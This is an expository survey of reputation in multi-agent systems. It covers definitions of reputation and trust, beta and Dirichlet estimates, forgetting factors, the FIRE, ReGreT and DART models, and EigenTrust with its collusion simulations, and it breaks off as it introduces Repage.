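# How reputation is defined and estimated in multi-agent systems

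## What "reputation" refers to among software agents

A multi-agent system consists of programs, called agents, that choose their own actions and interact with one another or with people. Before one agent hires, pays or helps another, it needs some idea of how the other will behave, and "reputation" is the usual word for the information it relies on. Some researchers use the word to mean a record of past conduct, others the opinion of a group, and others something closer to a forecast.

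The need for reputation is greatest in open systems, which strangers can enter and leave as they like. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes how this openness complicates the choice of a partner. The agents work for different owners with different aims, and several may offer the same service at different quality. An agent can also sell shoddy goods, leave once it is paid, and return under a new identity.

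Ordinary computer security does little about this. Cryptography can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not whether the sender will do a good job. A central authority can enforce rules about which actions are allowed. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011) point out in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* that it has more trouble with quality, partly because whether a deal went well depends on what the buyer wanted. The agents therefore have to judge one another and avoid the ones that behave badly.

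Much of the early work on these questions used simulations, or marketplaces such as eBay where the traders are people. Programs now trade on their own account too. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) describe an emerging economy in which agents transact faster and in greater numbers than people can directly oversee. One part of it is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents. According to *AgentValve* (2026), its contracts have run on the main network of the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a handle, and a reputation registry stores feedback from clients. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the intended use, a client looks up the feedback before picking an agent and adds its own after the job.

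In ERC-8004, an agent's handle is a token that its owner can transfer, so it does not reliably identify the party behind it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes the "protocol identity" that ERC-8004 supplies from an "economic identity", roughly the party behind the address, which the standard does not supply. Xiong and colleagues, whose measurements *AgentValve* cites, found that feedback under ERC-8004 rarely includes declared evidence that the client and the agent ever did business.

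### A buyer, two sellers, and the word "trust"

Suppose a buyer agent needs a delivery and can choose between two sellers it barely knows. Seller A has made 10 deliveries, 9 of them good. Seller B has made 60, 48 of them good. A and B are the targets, the agents whose reputations the buyer estimates. A rater is any agent that evaluates a target after dealing with it or watching it deal with others. A witness is a rater that reports its evaluation to another agent. The distinction matters because a witness's report may differ from its actual evaluation.

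Trust, unlike reputation, belongs to the agent that has to decide. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, finds two senses of it in the literature. "Reliability trust" is one agent's estimate of how probable it is that another will do what is needed. "Decision trust" is willingness to depend on the other in a given situation. Jøsang gives the example of a worn-out rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person who thinks it might snap will refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but will use it in a real fire, because the alternatives have changed while the estimate of the rope has not. Similarly, the buyer might rely on seller B for a box of pencils but not for a machine part that it cannot replace, even though its estimate of B is the same.

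Jøsang defines reputation as how people in general see or judge the target. Reputation influences trust but does not determine it, so someone can sensibly say "I trust you despite your bad reputation" when private experience outweighs the common view. Recent work on AI agents makes a similar distinction. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat reputation as a public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that an agent sets according to the task. In the experiments of *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), the prompt given to the language models defined reputation as a group's collective belief and trust as a matter of individual judgment.

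Balke and colleagues, in a classification of computer models, distinguish trust from reputation differently. They speak of trust when an agent uses only its own experience and of reputation when it also uses reports from others. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir call this distinction very questionable. In their view, trust involves a decision to rely on someone, whatever information led to it. Their usage seems better, since a witness's report can change whom an agent trusts.

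### What reputation is supposed to fix

Economists attribute the buyer's difficulty to two kinds of missing information, which Tadelis illustrates with a holiday flat in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. The owner may know that the flat is defective and rent it out anyway. This is an example of adverse selection, in which one side has hidden information about quality and the other cannot tell good offers from bad. Or the flat may be fine, but the owner may skimp on cleaning between guests. Economists call this moral hazard because quality depends on an action that the other side cannot see.

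Either one can stop trade that would have benefited everybody. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Witkowski, 2012) describes the moral hazard case for online auctions. The buyer has to pay before the seller ships, and once the seller has the money, it does better by shipping something inferior or nothing. A buyer who foresees this does not pay, so no sale takes place.

Ratings help with adverse selection by giving buyers information. Every customer who orders a given camera receives the same model, so one customer's review helps the next one predict what they will get. Ratings also help with moral hazard, because an auction seller chooses whether to cooperate with each new buyer, and the threat of a bad rating gives it a reason to do so. Witkowski calls the first kind of system "signaling", as in Amazon's product reviews, and the second "sanctioning", as in eBay's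 seller ratings.

It is unclear which problem the buyer faces with A and B. If B fails more often because it has worse equipment, its 12 bad deliveries are evidence of a fairly stable limitation. If A and B are equally capable and each is sometimes tempted to cheat, the counts show only their past choices, and the buyer should also consider what a seller stands to lose by cheating next time. Tadelis notes that both problems can occur together. Much of the disagreement over definitions seems to arise because researchers have one problem or the other in mind.

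### The definitions

*Modelling and analysing relations between entities* (Koźlak, Zygmunt and Nawarecki, 2013) lists five meanings of reputation in use. The paper itself is about finding influential people in telephone and blog networks, and its list comes from *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, a 2002 book by Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci that surveys the concept across several disciplines. The buyer would need to look for something different under each meaning.

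- Reputation is history, that is, knowledge of how a partner behaved before. The buyer would find out how many deliveries each seller has made and how they turned out.
- Reputation is a positive perception of an individual. The buyer would find out how well the other agents in the market regard A and B.
- In economic theories, reputation is a factor that goes with advertising and affects sales and profit. The buyer would find out how much business each seller's name brings in.
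- In definitions from game theory, reputation is information from third parties about a partner's behaviour. The buyer would find witnesses and ask what they have to report about A and B.
- Reputation is an evaluation of the future advantages of cooperating with someone. The buyer would find out what it can expect to gain from dealing with each seller from now on.

Game theorists also use a sixth meaning, missing from the list, in which reputation is a belief about the target's type, a lasting hidden trait such as honesty. The buyer would learn the probability that each seller is the honest type. Kreps and Wilson started the models that use this meaning in 1982. Witkowski recounts that in these models, even a small suspicion that a player is committed to cooperating can lead a purely calculating player to cooperate as well.

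These questions can favour different sellers. A has the cleaner record, but B's is longer. B may be well regarded in the market simply because it has been around longer. A witness may be a competitor of one of them. Even someone who fully accepts the first definition still has to turn counts of good and bad outcomes into a predicted probability, usually with a formula called the beta estimate.

The entry on the list that defines reputation as "positive perception" is too narrow, because it excludes bad reputations. Conte and Paolucci cannot mean this, since their theory concerns how both good and bad evaluations spread through a group. Squazzoni's review of *Reputation in Artificial Societies* describes their simulations of agents that acquire a bad name they do not deserve. Jøsang's wording includes both kinds of reputation, since it covers whatever people in general think of the target.

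The entry that credits game theory with third-party information is also doubtful. Squazzoni reports that Conte and Paolucci make nearly the opposite criticism, that game theorists look at the agent that has the reputation but ignore the agents that confer it, and so leave out how evaluations pass from one agent to the next. The two statements may be compatible, since some game-theoretic models let a player act on what it knows of a partner's conduct towards others without modelling the talk that would spread such knowledge. Still, the label is not evidence that game theorists in general understand reputation as hearsay.

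Unlike the others, the economic entry takes the seller's perspective and concerns what a good name is worth to its holder. *Computational Models of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, 2002) cites studies in which a seller's reputation significantly influenced prices in online auctions, and others that treat a firm's name as an asset its owner can sell. For buyers, such sales are mostly a risk, because the agent using a name may not be the one that earned it.

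### Definitions that combine several meanings

Actual definitions often combine several entries. *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002) defines reputation as a "perception that an agent creates through past actions about its intentions and norms". The perception corresponds to the regard of others, the past actions to history, and the intentions and norms roughly to a hidden type. The paper adds that an agent's reputation depends on which agents the evaluator asks, which brings in third parties. Seller A can therefore have different reputations with two buyers who have different acquaintances, whereas on eBay everyone sees the same score.

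Mui and colleagues define trust as an agent's expectation about another's future behaviour, based on the history of their encounters. They also describe work by Houser and Wooders on eBay auctions, in which a seller's reputation is the probability that it will deliver after receiving payment. A record or an opinion of the seller would be evidence for this probability rather than the reputation itself.

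*Intelligent AI Delegation* mixes the meanings in much the same way. It describes reputation as a history, then as a proxy for an agent's "latent reliability and alignment", which is a hidden trait, and later as an asset whose loss would reduce the agent's future earnings. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents a platform that agents can query for the community's opinion of a data source or tool before they use it. The platform computes this opinion from ratings that agents submit with evidence after use, so the opinion is in practice a summary of a record.

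Because definitions of reputation differ, two systems can both produce a "reputation score" while estimating different things, and testing one may provide little information about the other.

### Direct and indirect reputation

Uses of the word can also be sorted by where an evaluation comes from, whatever is being evaluated, as in Mui's typology. It first separates the reputation of a group, such as a firm, from that of an individual. It then classes individual reputation as direct if the evaluating agent has first-hand evidence and indirect if it does not, and subdivides each type further.

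| Kind of reputation | Source of the evaluation | The buyer's situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, encounter-derived | The agent's own dealings with the target | It has bought from A before |
| Direct, observed | The target's dealings with others | It has watched A deliver to other agents |
| Indirect, prior-derived | The agent's assumptions about strangers | It knows nothing about A and starts from a default |
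| Indirect, group-derived | The standing of a group the target belongs to | It knows other sellers from A's firm |
| Indirect, propagated | Word of mouth | A witness tells it about A |

An open system needs a default reputation for newcomers, and designers have chosen different ones. Zacharia and Maes, in a rating system from 1999, gave new agents the lowest possible value. Mui explains that this removes the incentive for an agent to discard its identity and return under another, because its reputation can never fall below the starting value. The drawback is that an honest newcomer looks as bad as a known cheat. Nowak and Sigmund's agents assume neither good nor bad of a stranger, and Mui's own probabilistic model treats every value as equally likely at the start. Newcomers fare better under these two defaults, but a cheat can still gain from taking a new name.

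The line between direct and indirect reputation is less clear than it looks in the table. Mui counts eBay's ratings as observed reputation, and so as direct, even for a buyer who has never met the seller and only reads what earlier customers wrote. Those ratings could just as well be called word of mouth. The distinction matters when a buyer evaluates seller A's 9 good deliveries out of 10. If the buyer saw the deliveries itself, or can check them in a log that nobody can alter, it only has to judge A. If the figure comes from other agents, the buyer also has to judge whether they are telling the truth.

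## Reputation as a record of past behaviour

A buyer can check whether a seller's last parcel arrived intact, but cannot inspect the seller's intentions, and a seller can easily make promises it won't keep. Researchers who define reputation as history therefore use what the buyer can check. If a seller behaves at all consistently, a count of its good and bad deliveries should predict the next one better than anything the seller says about itself.

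Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, state the assumptions behind this position. In their model, each agent treats all its customers alike and has a fixed way of behaving, which may be complicated but does not respond to rewards or sanctions. A record therefore helps buyers tell good agents from bad ones but does not make agents behave well, so the model addresses adverse selection but not moral hazard.

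Suppose the buyer saw every delivery the two sellers made, so its records are first-hand. Seller A made 9 good deliveries out of 10, and seller B made 48 out of 60.

The simplest score is the share of good outcomes, or the mean rating if raters use numbers. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2016) list several such systems in *Reputation*, a review of the field. A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.80. This score works poorly for short records. A seller with one good delivery in one try scores 1.00, which is higher than A and higher than a seller with 999 good deliveries in 1,000. A bad first delivery gives a seller a score of 0. An agent with one success in two tries and an agent with 100 in 200 both score 0.5, but Wang and colleagues point out that the buyer should be far more confident about the second figure.

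### The beta estimate

The usual repair comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. Suppose a seller delivers well with some fixed probability p that the buyer does not know. Before it has seen any deliveries, the buyer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is called the prior. The buyer then sees r successes and s failures. If the true probability were p, the chance of that particular sequence would be pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' theorem, and because the prior was flat, the buyer should now weight each possible value of p in proportion to this number. The weights form a curve called a beta distribution, and the average of p over the curve is

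∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This average is the beta estimate. It is also the probability the buyer should give to the next delivery being good.

Jøsang and Ismail work through a case with seven good outcomes and one bad, which gives 8/10 = 0.8. This is the mean of the curve, although they call it the "most likely value". The curve peaks at 7/8, which is the plain average of the outcomes. The mean is lower than the peak because the curve has a long tail towards lower values of p.

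The flat prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary deliveries to every record, one good and one bad. A seller with no record therefore scores 1/2, and a seller with one good delivery and no bad ones scores 2/3 instead of 1. As real deliveries accumulate, the imaginary ones matter less. The standard deviation of the curve measures the buyer's remaining uncertainty, and it equals the square root of m(1 − m)/(r + s + 3), where m is the beta estimate.

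| | Seller A (9 of 10 good) | Seller B (48 of 60 good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Beta estimate | 10/12 = 0.83 | 49/62 = 0.79 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Estimate minus two standard deviations | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Probability that the true rate is below 0.7 | 11% | 5% |

A is still ahead, but by 4 points instead of 10, and the probability that A's true rate is higher than B's is only about 68%.

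Whether a cautious buyer should prefer B depends on how many deliveries it commits to. For a single delivery, A is the better choice however cautious the buyer is, because the delivery either succeeds or fails and the beta estimate is already the chance of success. The standard deviation matters when the buyer commits to a long run of deliveries. A buyer that signs up for a year and cannot tolerate losing more than about 30% of its parcels is roughly twice as likely to exceed that limit with A. If the buyer can leave after a few bad deliveries, the uncertainty about A matters less and may even be a reason to try A, which could turn out much better than B.

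Doubts about the prior are another reason to prefer B. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, use a more general formula, (r + Ca)/(r + s + C), where a is the base rate, the score of an agent with no record, and C is the number of imaginary deliveries. The ordinary beta estimate has a = 1/2 and C = 2. A designer who wants scores to react less to new ratings can choose a larger C. If a stays at 1/2, B overtakes A when C is a little over 4, and with C = 10, A drops to 0.70 and B only to 0.76. Jøsang and Haller also suggest setting the base rate to the average score in the community. If that average is 0.8, A leads again even with C = 10, by 0.85 to 0.80. The ranking of these two sellers therefore partly depends on a number that neither of them had any influence on, and it would be a mistake to read much into a gap of 4 points.

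Some systems report the buyer's confidence as a separate number. Wang and colleagues define certainty as the area of the beta curve that lies above the flat line of the prior. It is 0 for an agent with no record and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. The buyer's certainty is about 0.60 for A and 0.75 for B. Certainty is also lower when the evidence is mixed, so an agent with 30 successes in 60 tries gets a lower value than B. A simpler measure that they attribute to Jøsang, (r + s)/(r + s + 2), depends only on the number of observations.

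### Graded ratings

Many outcomes are partly good and partly bad. Jøsang and Ismail let a rater split one delivery between the good count, r, and the bad count, s, so a parcel that arrives intact but late might add 0.5 to each. A rater can also scale both numbers by the value of the deal, so that a hundred sales of pencils need not outweigh one sale of an expensive machine.

Dividing outcomes in this way loses information, however. An agent that is always mediocre ends up with the same counts as one that is excellent half the time and terrible the other half. Jøsang and Haller therefore replace the beta distribution with its extension to more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution. The buyer keeps a separate count for each of k grades and estimates the probability of each grade. If the target has received R ratings of a given grade and n ratings in total, the estimate for that grade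 is

(R + 2/k) / (n + 2).

The estimate still includes the two imaginary ratings, now shared equally among the grades. Jøsang and Haller reject a flat prior, which would give every grade a full imaginary rating, because estimates on a scale with many grades would then respond too slowly to ratings. With a flat prior on a scale of 100 grades, an agent that had received the same grade in all 100 of its ratings would still have an estimate of only about one half for that grade.

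Their example uses five grades, from "mediocre" at the bottom to "excellent" at the top. One service receives ten "average" ratings, so its estimated probability of an "average" rating is 10.4/12, or 0.87, and each of the other grades gets 0.03. Another service receives five "mediocre" and five "excellent" ratings, which gives each of those grades 0.45. If the grades are converted to points from 0 to 1 and averaged, both services score 0.5. A buyer that can accept average work but not the lowest grade needs the five separate estimates to tell the services apart.

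### Forgetting old behaviour

The main objection to the beta estimate is that it assumes p never changes. A seller may hire new staff or replace its software, and its earlier record then no longer reflects how it behaves. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, consider this assumption untenable in practice and give the example of an agent that switches between a normal mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode.

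The most common approach is to give older evidence less weight. Jøsang and Ismail do this with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. When a new outcome arrives, the buyer multiplies its existing counts by this factor before adding the new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the latest delivery counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, and the one before that as 0.81.

With forgetting, the order of events affects the estimate. If A's one failure was its most recent delivery, its nine successes have weights from 0.9 down to 0.9⁹, which add up to 5.51, while the failure has its full weight of 1. The estimate is then (5.51 + 1)/(5.51 + 1 + 2), or about 0.77. If the failure had come first, the estimate would be 0.84. Without forgetting, it is 0.83 in both cases.

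Forgetting also reduces the weight of B's record. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of an endless series of deliveries add up to only 10, so B's 60 deliveries count as 10 and A's 10 count as 6.5. If one in five of B's deliveries fails at regular intervals, B's estimate moves between 0.71 and 0.78 depending on how recently a delivery failed. Its standard deviation rises from 0.05 to about 0.12, compared with 0.14 for A. B therefore loses most of the advantage of its long record, which was the main argument for B.

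For the same reason, even a perfect seller cannot score above 11/12, or 0.92, with a factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0, where only the last delivery counts, the maximum is 2/3. ElSalamouny and colleagues describe this as a limit on certainty. However long the buyer watches, it never becomes more certain than it would be after a few observations without forgetting. They put the limit at eight observations for a factor of 0.9, though their formula gives ten.

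### When forgetting helps

To find out when forgetting improves predictions, ElSalamouny and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to represent agents whose behaviour changes. The agent is in one of several states, each with its own probability of success, and after every interaction it either stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The buyer sees the outcomes but not the states. For such agents, they derived a formula for the long-run error of the beta estimate with forgetting, meaning the average squared difference between the estimate and the true probability that the next interaction succeeds.

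They then applied the formula to an agent with four states, in which it succeeds with probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 respectively. They varied the agent's stability (the probability that it stays in its current state) and gave it an equal chance of moving to each of the other three states.

- When stability was below 0.5, the error was smallest with almost no forgetting. Such an agent has probably left its recent state by the next interaction, so recent outcomes are a poor guide, and the long-run average does better. At a stability of 0.25 every state is equally likely to come next, so the next interaction always succeeds with probability 0.5, which the full record reveals.
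- When stability was above 0.5, some forgetting helped, but the buyer had to choose the factor well. Too low a factor leaves too few observations to estimate the current state, and too high a factor mixes in outcomes from earlier states.
- When stability was above 0.9, the error became very sensitive to the choice of factor. At a stability of exactly 1 the agent never changes, and the ordinary beta estimate is best again.

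Forgetting old observations helps when an agent's state lasts a while but eventually changes, as when a seller moves to a worse warehouse. It does not help with a seller that picks a courier at random for each parcel, even though that seller's results may look just as uneven.

A buyer rarely knows which kind of seller it has. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a rule from Buchegger and Le Boudec, who set the factor to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of interactions over which behaviour should stay the same. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to m = 10. The rule gives no method for estimating m, so the buyer still has to work out how long the seller's behaviour will stay the same. ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer to model the hidden states directly. This is more principled, but I expect ten deliveries to be far too few to estimate four states and the probabilities of moving between them.

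### Recency in ReGreT and FIRE

In two well-known reputation models, ReGreT (Sabater and Sierra, 2001) and FIRE (2004), each agent keeps its own database of ratings. Both models combine several sources of information, but each has a component that uses only the agent's direct experience. The agent rates its partner from −1 to +1 after every interaction, and this component calculates the partner's score as a weighted average of those ratings, with recent ones counting for more. The average includes only actual ratings, so a partner with one perfect rating gets a perfect score.

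*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) first used ReGreT's direct-experience component unchanged, but later replaced its weights. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) explains that ReGreT weights each rating in proportion to the clock time at which the agent recorded it, so the result depends on when the clock started. Suppose A delivers every day for nine days and fails on the tenth, and each success is rated +1 and the failure −1. If these are days 1 to 10, the failure has ten times the weight of the first success, and ReGreT's score is 0.64. If the same record covers days 101 to 110, the weights are almost equal and the score is 0.79, close to the unweighted 0.80.

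FIRE instead weights a rating of age t by e^(−t/λ), where the designer chooses λ. Huynh and colleagues show how to choose λ so that a five-day-old rating has half the weight of a new one, which requires a λ of about 7.2 days. A's score is then 0.65 whether it starts on day 1 or day 101.

They also object that ReGreT's weights stay the same however much time has passed since the last rating. FIRE only partly fixes this. If the buyer waits a year, all of FIRE's weights shrink by the same proportion, so the score, which is a weighted average, does not change. FIRE also calculates the score's reliability, which does fall, because it depends on the sum of the weights. Jøsang and Haller's system fades old ratings once per period whether or not new ones arrive, so an inactive agent's score drifts back towards the base rate. Jøsang and Ismail's system fades them only when a new rating arrives, so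 a seller that stops trading keeps its old score indefinitely.

FIRE's reliability also falls when ratings disagree with one another. This adds information only when ratings are graded, because if every rating is +1 or −1, the success rate already determines how much they vary. For example, ten ratings of 0 have the same average as an even mix of −1 and +1, but the first set has the highest possible value on this measure and the second has half of it. The agent thus recovers some of the information that a Dirichlet record would have shown.

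The 2004 tests provide some evidence that an agent's first-hand experience should be treated separately from other agents' ratings. In a simulated market, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more than agents using SPORAS, Zacharia and Maes's system, which pools everyone's ratings. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra weight FIRE gives to an agent's own experience. That explanation is plausible, but the market's design favoured first-hand experience. Service got worse with distance between provider and customer, so another customer's rating partly reflected that customer's location.

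### Detecting change and separating tasks

The buyer can check whether the target has changed, rather than fading all records at one rate. Wang and colleagues treat the buyer's own past record like an adviser making predictions. The buyer gives its history more weight when new behaviour matches the record and less when it does not, so nobody has to choose a forgetting factor. An agent that keeps changing also ends up with a low certainty, so the buyer has reason to be cautious even if the estimated probability is high.

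They tested the method on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each, by predicting every rating from the ones before it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed factor, 0.82. The improvement is tiny and the sample is small. The stronger argument for the method is that it did as well as a fixed factor that could only be identified after seeing the results. Still, an error of 0.34 is more than one star on Amazon's five-star scale, so neither method predicted individual ratings well. In simulations, no method could predict an agent that switched between good and bad service every two steps, though a person would quickly spot the pattern.

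A seller's success rate can change over time because its tasks change. If it is reliable with books and careless with glass, its overall rate rises and falls with the mix of orders. Taylor and colleagues point out that fading is unsuitable here, because an old delivery of glass is better evidence about the next delivery of glass than yesterday's delivery of books is. They describe systems that select or weight past interactions by how similar the circumstances were. POYRAZ, for example, uses a formal description of contexts to determine which ratings are relevant. FIRE keeps separate scores for different aspects of a deal, such as price, quality and delivery date. This is useful when buyers care about different things, but does not by itself separate books from glass.

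Scoring each type of good separately leaves less evidence for each score. Suppose 6 of A's 10 deliveries were books, all good, and 4 were glass, of which 3 were good. The beta estimates are 7/8 = 0.88 for books and 4/6 = 0.67 for glass, and the standard deviation for glass is 0.18. The glass score is more relevant to a buyer of glass than A's overall score, but the buyer should trust it much less. B has 60 deliveries, which would be enough data to make the same split worthwhile.

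### Scoring language-model agents

Task-specific records are more attractive for agents built on language models, since one model may write good code but handle databases badly. Success is also harder to define for these agents. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating program splits a job into subtasks, assigns them to language-model agents and updates each agent's reputation from the results. The coordinator checks the work itself, so the record is first-hand.

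DART does not reduce success to a single yes or no. After each task, it combines five measurements into a performance score:

- whether the agent completed the task, as 0 or 1
- the quality of the output, as rated by the language model GPT-4o
- the result of a verification step, such as running test cases or comparing the answer with a known one
- how well the agent's skill profile matched the task
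- how late the agent finished, which counts against it

The new reputation is a weighted average of the old reputation and this performance score, after deductions for the agent's lifetime failure rate and for recent irregularities. The weight on the old reputation is a forgetting factor, while the lifetime failure rate keeps old failures in the calculation.

Some of these components fit the idea of a behavioural record better than others. A test result is an observation of what the agent did, while GPT-4o's rating is another model's opinion of it. The skill match describes the assignment, so an agent can gain reputation from receiving suitable tasks. DART's score also has no counterpart to the standard deviation, so there is no way to tell from a reputation of 0.8 whether it is based on 5 tasks or 500.

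Kumal and colleagues tested the system with 19 agents on 150 tasks, including database queries and operating-system commands, and repeated the run five times. When the coordinator assigned tasks by skill alone, agents succeeded on 89.1% of them. Adding reputation raised this to 90.4%, and the full system, which also included workload balancing, incentives and anomaly detection, reached 93.3%. The 1.3-point gain from reputation alone could be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points.

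DART's assignment rule may explain part of this. It picks agents at random, favouring better-suited ones, but an agent with the best possible suitability score is at most 2.7 times as likely to get a task as one with the worst. A more accurate reputation score would not help much under this rule, because the coordinator would still send many tasks to agents it had good reason to avoid.

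## Reputation as how others regard an agent

Many researchers treat an agent's reputation as how other agents regard it. This matches ordinary speech, in which a seller that nobody has heard of has no reputation. Seller A's 9 good deliveries out of 10 would be on its record even if nobody else in the market knew about them, but Seller A would then have no reputation in this sense.

The main argument for this definition is that agents act on what they believe about one another, whether or not the belief is accurate. Suppose a rumour spreads that seller B steals parcels. B's record of 48 good deliveries out of 60 stays the same, but its customers leave. Predicting how much business B will get next week therefore requires knowing about the rumour. The definition also explains how a reputation can be undeserved, which is puzzling if reputation is simply the record. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci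 (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, point out that agents acquire reputations without wanting them and even without knowing about them. An agent can do little to correct a reputation it does not know about.

Researchers who take this view disagree about what a reputation consists of. Some combine group members' opinions of an agent into one score. Conte and Paolucci instead look at what members tell one another about the agent, which may differ from what any of them thinks.

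### Counting links

The simplest way to measure a group's regard for an agent is to draw the group as a network and count the links that point to the agent. Koźlak and colleagues did this for bloggers on the Polish portal Salon24. Links ran from commenters to the bloggers whose posts they commented on. They treated a blogger's incoming links as a sign of attraction, which may represent influence or reputation, and outgoing links as a sign of activity.

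Koźlak and colleagues square a blogger's number of incoming links and divide by the number of outgoing links to pick out bloggers who receive far more attention than they give. A blogger with 200 incoming and 50 outgoing links scores 800. One with 20 and 5 has the same four-to-one ratio but scores only 80, because squaring gives extra weight to the number of incoming links. Some bloggers scored in the tens of thousands, and the researchers found the most active and influential ones among them, but they report no separate measure of influence to check the score against.

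This score has weaknesses as a measure of reputation. It counts angry comments the same as admiring ones, so it reflects attention rather than approval. Bloggers can also double their score by writing half as many comments elsewhere, even if nobody thinks better of them. Finally, every commenter counts equally, regardless of their own reputation in the group.

### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, use ratings instead of links and give more weight to ratings from well-regarded agents. They designed the algorithm for peer-to-peer networks, where computers download files directly from one another and some agents answer almost any request with a fake file. The algorithm relies on the assumption that agents that supply genuine files also rate others honestly.

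Each agent i first subtracts its bad downloads from agent j from its good ones, which gives sᵢⱼ. The algorithm replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total over all the agents that i has rated:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

The ratings that each agent gives are normalized to add up to 1. Without this step, an agent could give its accomplices arbitrarily high ratings.

The score of agent j, written tⱼ, is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the score of the rater. The designers also choose a few pre-trusted agents, such as the founders of the network, and reserve a fraction a of the total score for them. In each round, the new score is

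tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a pⱼ,

where the scores on the right come from the previous round. If j is pre-trusted, pⱼ is 1 divided by the number of pre-trusted agents, and otherwise it is 0. The first round starts with the whole score on the pre-trusted agents, and the algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. Mathematicians call a stable set of scores like this an eigenvector, hence the name.

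Suppose X, Y and Z have all downloaded files from one another, X is the only pre-trusted agent, and a is 0.2.

| Rater | Good minus bad downloads | Ratings after division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Y: 6, Z: 4 | Y: 0.6, Z: 0.4 |
| Y | X: 8, Z: 2 | X: 0.8, Z: 0.2 |
| Z | X: 3, Y: 3 | X: 0.5, Y: 0.5 |

In the first round, only X's ratings count, because X starts with the whole score. Y gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, Z gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and X keeps the reserved 0.20. In the second round, the ratings that Y and Z gave X also count, and X's score rises to 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.32) + 0.2 ≈ 0.64.

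| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Round 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Round 2 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Round 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Stable scores | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

X's score of 0.48 is its share of the group's total regard. Unlike the beta estimate, it does not give the probability that X's next file will be genuine. If X had given Y and Z net ratings of 60 and 40 instead of 6 and 4, every score would be the same. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are only relative, so two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both mediocre. They also note that replacing negative results with zero gives an agent that has sent someone only fakes the same rating as a stranger.

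The scores reflect the group's regard for each agent, but they also depend on which agents the designers choose to trust at the start. If Z is the pre-trusted agent and all the ratings stay the same, the stable scores are 0.34 for X, 0.31 for Y and 0.36 for Z, which moves Z from last place to first. A group of three exaggerates the effect. In simulations of larger networks, pre-trusted agents scored above average but rarely had the highest score.

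The designers need pre-trusted agents as a starting point because a clique could otherwise inflate its own scores. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 good agents, 3 of them pre-trusted, and added malicious agents that uploaded only fake files and gave all their ratings to one another. When 40% of the agents were malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake if agents picked their sources at random, and about 10% if they favoured sources with high scores. Much of that 10% came from good agents, which accidentally uploaded a bad file 5% of the time. Without pre-trusted agents, the attackers' mutual ratings raised their scores considerably.

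Attackers did better when they exploited the assumption that good suppliers are honest raters. In one simulation, some malicious agents supplied genuine files and then gave all their ratings to partners that uploaded fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, such a team could spread about 5,000 fakes. When each attacker mixed genuine and fake files itself, attackers could spread only about 2,500 with the same effort.

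Another experiment suggests that pooled regard can stop reflecting merit even when nobody cheats. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 good agents that always downloaded from the available source with the highest score. An agent with a small lead received more downloads and therefore more good ratings, which raised its score further, and it was on course to supply nearly all downloads of the files it held. A different agent took the lead in each run. The agents differed in the files they held and the time they spent online, so the leader may have deserved some advantage, but not one that kept growing. The problem largely disappeared when agents chose sources at random in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance of picking one that had no score. The agent that had dominated then supplied about 8% of the files. The 10% chance lets newcomers be chosen, but it also helps an attacker who has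 many fake identities.

### Image and what people say

EigenTrust computes reputation from agents' judgments of their own downloads. Giardini and colleagues consider this kind of reputation weak. They call the scores on sites like eBay "centralized image" because participants send their evaluations to an authority and do not talk to one another. EigenTrust can spread the calculation over many computers, but it also pools agents' own evaluations.

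In Conte and Paolucci's theory, image is an agent's own evaluation of a target, and reputation is the evaluation that circulates in a group. *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) describes two steps between image and reputation.

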